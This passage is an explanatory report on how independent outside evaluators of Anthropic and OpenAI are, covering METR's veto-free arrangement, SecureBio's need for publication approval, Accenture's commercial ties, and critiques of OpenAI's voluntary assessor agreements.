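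A favorable report is stronger evidence when the evaluator is more independent. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question those publicly. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, currently needs approval to publish. If a company can block a report, the absence of one doesn't show that the evaluator found nothing wrong. Anthropic is also paying Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already do business together. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has objected to such commercial relationships in an open letter.

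OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. These agreements are voluntary, and the companies still choose their evaluators and have considerable control over what the evaluators can examine.
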